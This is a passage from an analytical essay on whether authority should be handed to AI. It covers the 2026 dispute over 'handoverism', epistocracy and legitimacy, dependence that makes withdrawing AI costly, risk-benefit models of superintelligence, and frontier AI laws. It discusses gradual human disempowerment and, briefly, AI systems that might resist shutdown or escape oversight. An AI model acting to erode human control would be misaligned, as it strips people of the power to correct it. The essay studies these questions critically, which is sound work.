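
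A supporter could reply that AI would learn what people want and act on it, perhaps more faithfully than politicians do. It would still need a rule for combining conflicting wishes. Imagine three equal groups of voters who rank three uses of public money in these orders:

- hospitals, schools, tax cuts
- schools, tax cuts, hospitals
- tax cuts, hospitals, schools

Suppose an AI must choose between funding hospitals, funding schools and cutting taxes. Two thirds of voters prefer hospitals to schools, two thirds prefer schools to tax cuts, and two thirds prefer tax cuts to hospitals. Whatever the AI chooses, two thirds of voters would rather have something else. Elections don't solve this puzzle, which Condorcet described in the 18th century, but they let the losers organize and try again. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) argues that humanity has no single will for an AI to serve,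 so an authority that settled such conflicts permanently would create permanent losers.

This objection doesn't apply to every decision. People who disagree about budgets still want aircraft not to collide and scans to find tumours. AI could take over much of that work without having to settle any dispute about values.

### The dispute of November 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew a similar line when he answered Mills's Axios article of 25 November. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills had reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The article also described an old company slide with a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it received full corporate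 approval.

Mills also collected remarks by Amodei himself. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI might lead research projects and give people orders. He also described one possible future economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

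Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said he would reject autocracy even if it were more efficient. He opposed letting AI govern, but favoured letting it complete many tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei would also consider slowing or stopping some uses, for instance to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. Axios stood by its original report.

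Commentators disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. In the remarks Mills quotes, Amodei would give AI some very consequential decisions, but he never proposes giving it final authority over a society. The passage about distributing resources comes closest, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented it only as a possibility. The evidence about Anthropic's employees is thinner, because Mills doesn't say how many of them hold the view.

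Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had both spoken against a handover earlier that month, without naming Anthropic. Altman called it a "terrible idea". According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), he said that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, however capable it becomes. Wang worried more about whether people could keep control once AI systems build their own successors. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that he also criticized his industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left.

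Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The three men's companies all sell increasingly autonomous AI, and in these statements none of the men commits his company to leaving any particular decision to people.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief behind the dispute the "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay he adapted from a lecture at Harvard. He presents the essay as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said in the lecture that the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies, because people think this is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He said he despised the consensus.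 As evidence against it, he argued that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He accepted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors.

People who think a handover is inevitable may stop looking for ways to avoid it. An employee at a large AI lab told Teslo that he didn't prefer a handover but saw no other option once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz also considers a handover a bad solution, but he thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, company leaders who reject a handover but keep building have no workable plan for preventing one. That would be a reason to expect people to lose authority, but it wouldn't justify giving that authority to AI.

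### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Philosophers have argued about rule by the competent since Plato. Jason Brennan defends a modern version, "epistocracy", in *Against Democracy* (2016). He thinks incompetent voters have no right to impose their decisions on everyone else, just as jurors who ignore the evidence have no right to convict a defendant. The remedies he considers include extra votes for well-informed people and a statistical estimate of how the public would vote if it knew more. He values democracy only for its results and would replace it with any system that worked better.

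Brennan was writing about human voters, but his view of democracy as a tool would support handing authority to AI if AI governed better than people do. His jury principle supports much less, because it excludes incompetent decision-makers but doesn't give the most competent one a right to rule. For example, an attentive juror doesn't have to give up her seat because a retired judge would do the job better.

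David Estlund gives the best-known reply to epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that they should be in charge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. On his view, power over people needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The same objection would apply to an AI that outperformed people on every test, because people could reasonably disagree about which tests matter.

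One of Estlund's own examples supports the case for giving AI authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger has to obey even if he doesn't consent, because withholding consent would be wrong. If refusing AI's decisions leads to deaths, perhaps withholding consent to its authority is wrong too. But permanent rule over a society differs from the flight attendant's authority, which lasts only as long as the emergency and serves an aim that everyone there shares.

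Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* is more useful to supporters of giving AI authority. He argues that an authority is normally legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than they would by deciding for themselves. That could justify following an AI on drug doses. But Raz also recognized that in some matters deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, and a society's choice of its own aims is a plausible example.

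Other philosophers value democracy because it gives people equal standing. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from the facts that people's interests conflict and that everyone's judgment tends to favour their own interests. An equal vote lets people see that their society treats them as equals, even when they lose. A wise ruler might weigh everyone's interests fairly, but people would have to trust that the ruler was doing so.

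A supporter of handing authority to an AI could answer that everyone would be equal under it, since no person would rule another. This is a serious reply if nobody controls the AI. But the people who trained it would have had far more influence over its aims than anyone else. And if nothing could stop the AI from interfering in people's lives, everyone would be equally subject to domination by it.

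In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher extends Estlund's concern to rule by algorithm. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms increasingly prevents both. People could limit the use of algorithms or try to keep up, for example by working in partnership with them, but Danaher doubts that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. He is most pessimistic about decisions that depend on speed or on more data than a person can read. Other kinds of delegation may leave people more control.

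### Delegating without giving up self-government

Democracies already delegate important decisions to unelected experts. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target and left the Bank of England to choose the interest rate. The Bank publishes its committee's reasons and votes. The Treasury can take the decision back in extreme circumstances, and Parliament can change the law. Delegating decisions to AI might be compatible with self-government on the same conditions: a limited scope, understandable reasons and a power to take the authority back.

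Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task holds only if the task's scope is limited. Driving a car is clearly a task, but reducing road deaths could involve governing decisions such as lowering speed limits, closing streets and deciding who may drive. Narrow tasks can also add up to governing. If one AI forecasts the economy, another drafts budget options and a third ranks them, a minister who always picks the top option is no longer setting policy. Whether AI is governing depends on whether people choose the aim and see real alternatives, not on how long or difficult the task is.

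Not every citizen has to understand the reasons for a decision. Few people understand the models behind interest rates, but independent economists do, and they object in public when they disagree. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then judge AI only by its results or by asking other AI systems to check it.

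Results are enough to judge an AI by when everyone agrees on the measure, such as the number of crashes. Other AI systems could catch its errors and deception, but when people disagree about the aim, citizens would be choosing between verdicts they could not assess. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI monitoring to help people stay in control. Mowshowitz notes that this would also require a cap on the rate of AI progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

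The power to take authority back protects people when the other two conditions fail. If a system's scope has gradually expanded, or the reasons it gives turn out to be false, they can still stop using it. But they can lose this power without any change in the law.

### When taking authority back costs too much

A statute can let parliament switch off an AI system at any time, but someone else then has to do its work. Suppose a benefits agency with 1,000 caseworkers hands its decisions to AI and keeps the staff as a reserve. Each year 10% of them leave and the agency doesn't replace them, while the number of cases grows by 10% because each one now costs so little to decide.

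*share of cases people could take back = cases the remaining staff could decide ÷ cases the agency now handles*

| Years after delegation | Staff left | Cases (start = 100) | Share people could take back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 590 | 161 | 37% |
| 10 | 349 | 259 | 13% |

After ten years parliament has the same legal power, but if it switched the system off, the agency would have enough staff to decide only about one in eight cases. The example optimistically assumes that the remaining staff keep their skills, but people who rely on AI can lose theirs. The agency could hire and train more people if it had enough time. It could also buy a different AI system, which would end its dependence on one supplier but would not return the decisions to people.

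Dependence also makes the original argument for a handover harder to resist. Suppose hospitals save 900 of every 1,000 seriously ill patients without AI and 950 with it. Refusing AI at the start would mean 50 more deaths. If hospitals adopt it and doctors lose so much skill that they could save only 800 on their own, switching it off would mean 150 more deaths. Voters who had come to reject the system's aims might keep it anyway because they could not accept those deaths.

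Technical safeguards address only part of this problem. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and EconoTimes reports that Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its systems from resisting shutdown. These measures help if an AI would otherwise refuse to stop, but not if people depend on it too much to stop it. In that case, the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", as *Gradual Disempowerment* puts it.

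A legislature could make delegated authority expire every few years unless it votes to renew it. Before each vote, the agency would have to show that it could run essential services without the system for long enough to rebuild or replace it. If it couldn't, legislators would have no real choice but to renew the authority. Keeping people ready to take over would cost money, and in medicine some patients could die if doctors had to practise on cases that AI would have handled better. Practising on simulated cases could prevent some of those deaths, but hospitals would still have to pay doctors to maintain skills they might never need.

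## Whether benefits can justify imposing the risks

Safeguards take time, and if AI is about to cure major diseases, people will die because of the delay. Many people who want to build advanced AI quickly therefore argue that its benefits justify its risks. Whether they are right depends partly on how large the benefits and risks are, and partly on who has the right to decide for everyone exposed to those risks.

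### The benefits at their strongest

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He predicts it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan might double to 150 years. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so achieving that fall in cancer deaths one year sooner would save about 9 million lives.

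Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, although cells would still take days to grow and drugs would still need trials. He admits that he used no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong about the details. AI already provides some smaller benefits, such as helping doctors find more growths during colonoscopies.

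The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, now emphasizes the harm of delaying it. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a dangerous operation but will certainly die without it.

His simplest calculation compares two life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%:

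*(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40*

The result depends heavily on how much AI extends life. The table applies the same formula to people of different ages and to a smaller medical advance.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if people can expect 1,400 years | Break-even risk if they gain 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

With the modest advance, an old person would gain from gambles that a young person should refuse. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way and says that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner.

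In his fuller models, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. His formula puts the best wait at about three years, by which time the risk has halved. After that, the deaths that occur during any further delay outweigh the extra safety. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, but he says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

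In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper considers only people alive now, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations. The 97% figure is the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and few people would bet their lives and their children's on those odds.

### How much risk is growth worth?

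In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society has to choose how many years to use it.

Jones puts the value of a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should keep using AI until a year of life is worth this many times their yearly consumption:

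*growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10*

How soon people reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%. If γ is higher, people reach that point much sooner.

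| γ | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. At 1.5%, the same formula gives an acceptable total risk of about 10% when γ is 1. Jones calls his own figures for the yearly risk "completely made up", and nobody else has reliable figures.

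The economic case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on better medicine, not greater wealth. In a second version of the model, society accepts or rejects a single gamble at the start. With γ at 2, a risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%, because money can add only so much well-being. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, because longer life is the same kind of benefit as survival.

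Waiting can also change whether the benefits justify the risks. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model let society pause while AI became safer. In 2025 he reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### Who chooses, who gains and what else people could lose

The model has one planner who decides for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls society's ability to decide collectively "a big if". In practice, the decisions are made by a few companies and governments, whose leaders' interests may differ from everyone else's. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity should. A chief executive who stands to gain more than other people has a further reason to take the risk.

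The basic model also assumes that everyone gains equally. If all the growth went to half the population, the other half would face the same risk of death without any gain, so under the model they should reject the gamble. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble because extra money does more for them, but this helps justify the gamble only if they receive the money.

Finally, people in the model either die or survive and get richer. It leaves out the possibility that they survive but permanently lose control of their government. Suppose this outcome were added to the model and made every year of life 20% less valuable. In the second version, with 10% growth, γ at 2 and no medical gains, a 24% chance of losing self-government would cancel the whole benefit, even if AI carried no risk of extinction.

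That calculation still treats freedom as one item in the total, so enough money could offset its loss. Many philosophers think some risks are wrong to impose even when the total is positive.

### Consent and fair shares

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic comes close to meeting this condition, because drivers endanger one another but nearly all of them also benefit from being able to drive.

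To test such cases, Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect. For advanced AI, the roles might look like this:

| Group | Exposed to the risk | Benefits | Decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders and investors of AI companies | Yes | Very large if the company succeeds | Yes |
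| Customers | Yes | Useful services | Only whether to buy |
| People without access to AI | Yes | Few, at least at first | No |
| Future generations | Yes | Possibly very large | No |

People in the third row bear a risk so that people in the first two can benefit. Under Hansson's principle, this could be fair only if developers shared the benefits more widely or gave the people in the third row a real say.

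Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would be unworkable, because one person could block any power station, airport or vaccine factory, and nobody could legally drive. Exempting very small risks would help, but the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* says that nobody has found a credible way to set the cut-off, and that any cut-off would be implausible if it ignored the benefits. A veto also protects only people whom the technology might harm, and not patients who die waiting for a cure without having consented to the delay.

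Hansson's version avoids the veto because it requires a fair system rather than each person's agreement. But someone still has to judge whether the system is fair, and if the companies do, people without access to AI gain little.

### Risks that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998) offers a way to judge fairness without a vote. It holds that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints but do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

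They disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick illustrates the problem in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the choices:

- One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
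- The last saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names doctors already know.

Frick looks at each child's prospects before the decision (the *ex ante* view) and chooses the second vaccine. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can tell every family that they chose what was best for its child on the evidence available. They could not say this to the 1,000 named children if they chose the last vaccine.

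Bostrom argues for superintelligence in a similar way, claiming that the gamble would improve people's own life expectancy. If that were true of everyone, Frick's view would support the gamble. But someone who would never be able to afford the new medicine could reasonably reject the gamble, however much others gained.

Rüger objects that on Frick's view, ignorance can turn a wrong act into a permissible one. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage in a weak box or leave the other 25 with minor permanent injuries. If you can see who is in the weak box, under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque but nothing else changes, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the victim. Each then has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box, so on Frick's view you should let him do so.

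This would reward an AI company for not finding out whom its product will harm. Frick limits the problem by allowing people to act in ignorance only when spending more on finding out would be unreasonable. A company that skipped an affordable test could not use its ignorance as a defence.

The alternative, the *ex post* view, considers the people whom a practice will predictably harm and gives their injuries full weight. This makes it hard to permit any risky practice. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Each of ten million people like him has a one in a million chance of a severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be severely injured. Someone who loses an arm to debris has a stronger complaint than someone who misses a flight, so on the *ex post*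 view air travel would have to stop.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how they differ from cost-benefit analysts. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with.

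Endörfer proposes compensating the victims. If $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury, the airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance. The two schemes have the same expected value, so on the *ex ante* view Jeb would have no reason to reject the advance payment. But it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the 50 cents he already received was his compensation. If each victim is instead compensated in full, even the *ex post* view can permit air travel, because no victim still has a complaint strong enough to rule it out.

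Compensation works for many of AI's harms, including wrongly cancelled welfare benefits. It works less well when nobody can prove who the victims are. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the number of leukaemia cases among 1,000 people from 10 to 15. The chemical caused five of the cases, but nobody can tell which five. People could face the same difficulty if an AI system slowly weakened their skills or judgement. Compensation can't work at all if the harm is extinction, or if the courts that would award it have lost their power.

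### Living at someone else's discretion

Compensating people for a risk also doesn't address the wrong of domination. If a company could release a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe but decides not to, people are safe only because a few executives chose to hold back, much as a slave with a kind master is safe only because of the master's goodwill. Giving people cheaper medicine wouldn't end their dependence on the executives' choice.

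The trouble with this argument is that people depend on one another's restraint all the time. Any driver could swerve into a pedestrian, and a drug regulator's delay can kill patients who have no say in it. If all such power is domination, domination cannot be eliminated. Philip Pettit replies that power does not dominate people if they share control over its use. Drivers and regulators both answer to laws that voters can change.

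On that answer, companies may create risks as long as the people exposed can control them through institutions they share. But citizens of most countries have no vote in the United States or China, where most of the leading companies are based. Even if the American government were perfectly accountable, they would still depend on decisions they cannot influence.

### Precaution and harm that nobody can undo

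Cost-benefit models need probabilities, and for advanced AI these are little better than guesses. Hansson points out that experts sometimes get their figures wrong, and that for everyone else the chance of such an error may be a large part of the danger. He gives the example of a man who checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. If someone then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because much more now depends on his being right, even though he has learned nothing new about the gun.

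Hansson also argues that policymakers should not ignore early signs of danger just because scientists lack full proof. This idea is the core of the precautionary principle and is most persuasive when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a government can adopt an AI system now or wait a year to learn more. The system is equally likely to produce a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, and waiting would reduce the gain by 10.

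| Choice | Result if the system is good | Result if it is bad | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt now, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw it if it is bad | 100 | −8 | 46 |
| Wait, then adopt only if it is good | 90 | 0 | 45 |

Waiting is much better than adopting now with no way back, because the government can still reject the system. A simple cost-benefit test would nonetheless approve irreversible adoption, because its average net benefit is positive. If the government could withdraw the system cheaply, adopting now would be slightly better than waiting. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who use more elaborate models to show that delaying a transformative technology can also be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

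One reply is that death is also irreversible, and 170,000 people die each day of delay. Precaution that considers only the dangers of acting ignores these deaths. Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces some knowledge. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so an early pause may add little safety for each life lost to the delay.

This reply shows that delay needs a justification, but it doesn't show that the two losses are equally serious. A society that waits a year too long can still change its mind, although it can't bring back those who died. If it loses the ability to correct its institutions, it can't fix later mistakes, including those that kill people. This favors releasing AI in stages, with a tested way to withdraw it, over a rapid launch or a permanent ban.

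### Whether rivals would build it anyway

Developers often say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build the same thing. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously and lists several ways a pause could drive work underground, into military programmes or to less cooperative countries. If he is right, stopping could give up the benefits without removing the risk.

But whether a careful company lowers the risk depends on what happens to the rival. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's has a 6% chance.

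| What happens | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| Only the rival builds | 10% |
| The careful company builds, and the rival stops | 6% |
| Both build, and the risks are independent | 15.4% |

The excuse is good in the second row but bad in the third. The third seems closer to the present, since several companies are building advanced AI and none has withdrawn because another was more careful. A careful company might still help by developing safety methods that its rivals copy, or make things worse by pushing them to hurry, and its intentions don't determine which effect is larger.

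Every company in the race can also argue that the others would continue without it. If five companies each continue for that reason, together they produce the outcome that each calls inevitable. Each is still responsible for its part, just as a factory owner who poisons a river is to blame even if the factory upstream would have done it.

The argument is most convincing for a company that has a dangerous rival close behind, no binding agreement to join and good evidence that its involvement makes the result safer. Such a company should still use whatever lead it has. If it is four months ahead, it can spend most of that time on tests without losing its place. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, although the leading companies are so close together that it would be short.

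The argument that a company must keep up with its rivals can't justify opposing rules that would bind them all. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did has good reason to support a law or treaty that slows everyone. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. A company that lobbies against such limits is helping to create the competitive pressure it uses as an excuse.

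### The conditional argument from accountability

Several of these objections lead to the same conclusion. Benefits can help justify a risk, but the people exposed also need some power over it. The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI exposes people to serious risks that they did not choose and cannot avoid on their own.
2. A large total benefit is not enough to justify this. The terms must be ones that the people exposed could reasonably accept.
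3. They could reasonably accept such terms only if they can demand reasons, stop the activity and obtain redress.
4. Where people lack these powers, the benefits do not justify the risk.
5. Developers and governments should therefore provide the powers before they impose the risk.

The first step is hard to dispute, because people who never use a chatbot still live under governments that use AI and would still die in a global catastrophe. Committed utilitarians, who judge actions only by their total results, will reject the second step. They must then either accept that a company may risk other people's lives without asking them whenever it estimates that the benefits outweigh the risk, or explain in terms of results why that is wrong.

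The third step matters most, and each power in it addresses a different weakness in the case from benefits. People need reasons because a company's estimates may be wrong or self-serving. In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. People need a way to stop the activity because nobody can get every estimate right in advance. And they need redress because some will suffer harm even if the decision was sound, as Jeb did.

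One could object that some harms allow no redress, so the argument would forbid even a tiny risk of extinction, and therefore much of modern biology as well as AI. A better version of the argument requires redress only where it is possible. Where it is not, people need stronger powers to demand reasons and to stop the activity before the harm occurs.

In an emergency such as a deadly epidemic, a government may have to distribute a vaccine before it can consult anyone. It can still explain its decision afterwards, halt the programme if the vaccine proves dangerous and compensate anyone it injures. An emergency can justify postponing some accountability, but it does not remove the need for it. If AI companies could declare their own emergencies, they could postpone accountability whenever they chose.

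People could act through legislatures, courts and regulators, as they do for aircraft, so the argument does not require all eight billion of them to approve each model. Many people would still have no institution that represented them, which is the weakest point in applying the argument worldwide.

### Two reasons to demand accountability

Defenders of accountability often give two reasons for it without distinguishing them. One is that it lowers the risk, since people take more care when others can question, stop or penalize them. The other is that developers owe it to the people they endanger, whatever the outcome. Rahul Kumar, a contractualist whom Endörfer discusses, similarly distinguishes the benefits and burdens of permitting a kind of conduct from what it means to permit it at all.

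Suppose a company's safety work is so good that outside oversight would not reduce the risk any further. The first reason for oversight, reducing risk, would then no longer apply. The second would remain, because people would still depend on the company's goodwill.

How much harm from delay a safety review can justify also depends on the reason for the review. Suppose a review delays a treatment by three months, and the treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 25,000 deaths. If the only aim is to lower risk, the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more deaths than that on average. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, it would have to reduce the probability by more than 1 in 4,000. A review may well achieve this, but whether it does is an empirical question, and a badly designed review could fall short.

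If accountability is owed, a rule doesn't have to pass that test every time. Courts give defendants a fair trial even when everybody is confident of the verdict. But few people would sacrifice an unlimited number of lives for a procedure, so the second reason has limits too. It supports giving people some real control, but it is little help in deciding whether a review should take three weeks or three months.

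### When accountability costs lives or protects large firms

Critics of accountability rules reply that such rules can do serious harm. Bostrom warns that hasty regulation may produce "safety theater", in which useful applications slow down and companies tick boxes instead of reducing risk. Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks approval should arguably have taken about two.

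Medicine also shows that accountability and progress can go together. People asked to join a drug trial receive an explanation and can refuse. Those who join can leave at any time, and independent monitors can stop the trial if the drug proves dangerous. These protections slow research, but they help doctors and patients trust the results. Amodei himself says that trials are slow in large part because the effects of drugs that barely work are hard to measure, and that drugs with large benefits move faster.

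How many deaths a rule would cause through delay also depends on what it covers. A tool that searches for new antibiotics and a general-purpose model that could take over much of a government's work carry different risks, and a rule can delay one without delaying the other. The claim that delay leads to deaths is strongest against rules that delay both. It is weaker against a rule limited to the most capable general models, but it still has some force because Amodei expects those models to do much of the medical research.

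Rules meant to restrain large companies can also protect them from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Start-ups may then close or sell themselves to larger rivals, leaving people dependent on fewer companies, which is a serious problem for anyone worried about domination.

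Lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small companies or paying for public testing that every developer can use. But an exempt company can copy or adapt a powerful model and cause as much harm as a large one. Duties based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but they require testing the model, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

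## Rules that make developers answer before harm occurs

Laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly require them to explain what they are doing. These laws do much less to let anyone stop a company or obtain redress, the other two powers in the argument from accountability. Lawmakers rely on five tools.

| Tool | What it reveals | Who sees it | What can follow |
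| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | How a company plans to find and limit dangers | Everyone | A fine if the company breaks its own plan |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do in tests | The company, sometimes a regulator | The company delays or restricts the model |
| Independent audit | Whether outsiders accept the company's claims | The company, and the public if someone publishes it | Pressure, or a penalty where a law provides one |
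| Incident report | What went wrong | A public agency | An investigation or new rules |
| Whistleblowing | What the company has kept quiet | A regulator or senior manager | An investigation, and damages if the company retaliates |

### The laws compared

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still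 comply with the Act.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including outside assessment, security and the risks of using their models internally. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

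New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as The Paypers describes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main threshold | 10^25 calculations | 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
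| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

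For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million would be about ten minutes of revenue. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, whereas SB 53 gives California's attorney general only the power to sue for the fine.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

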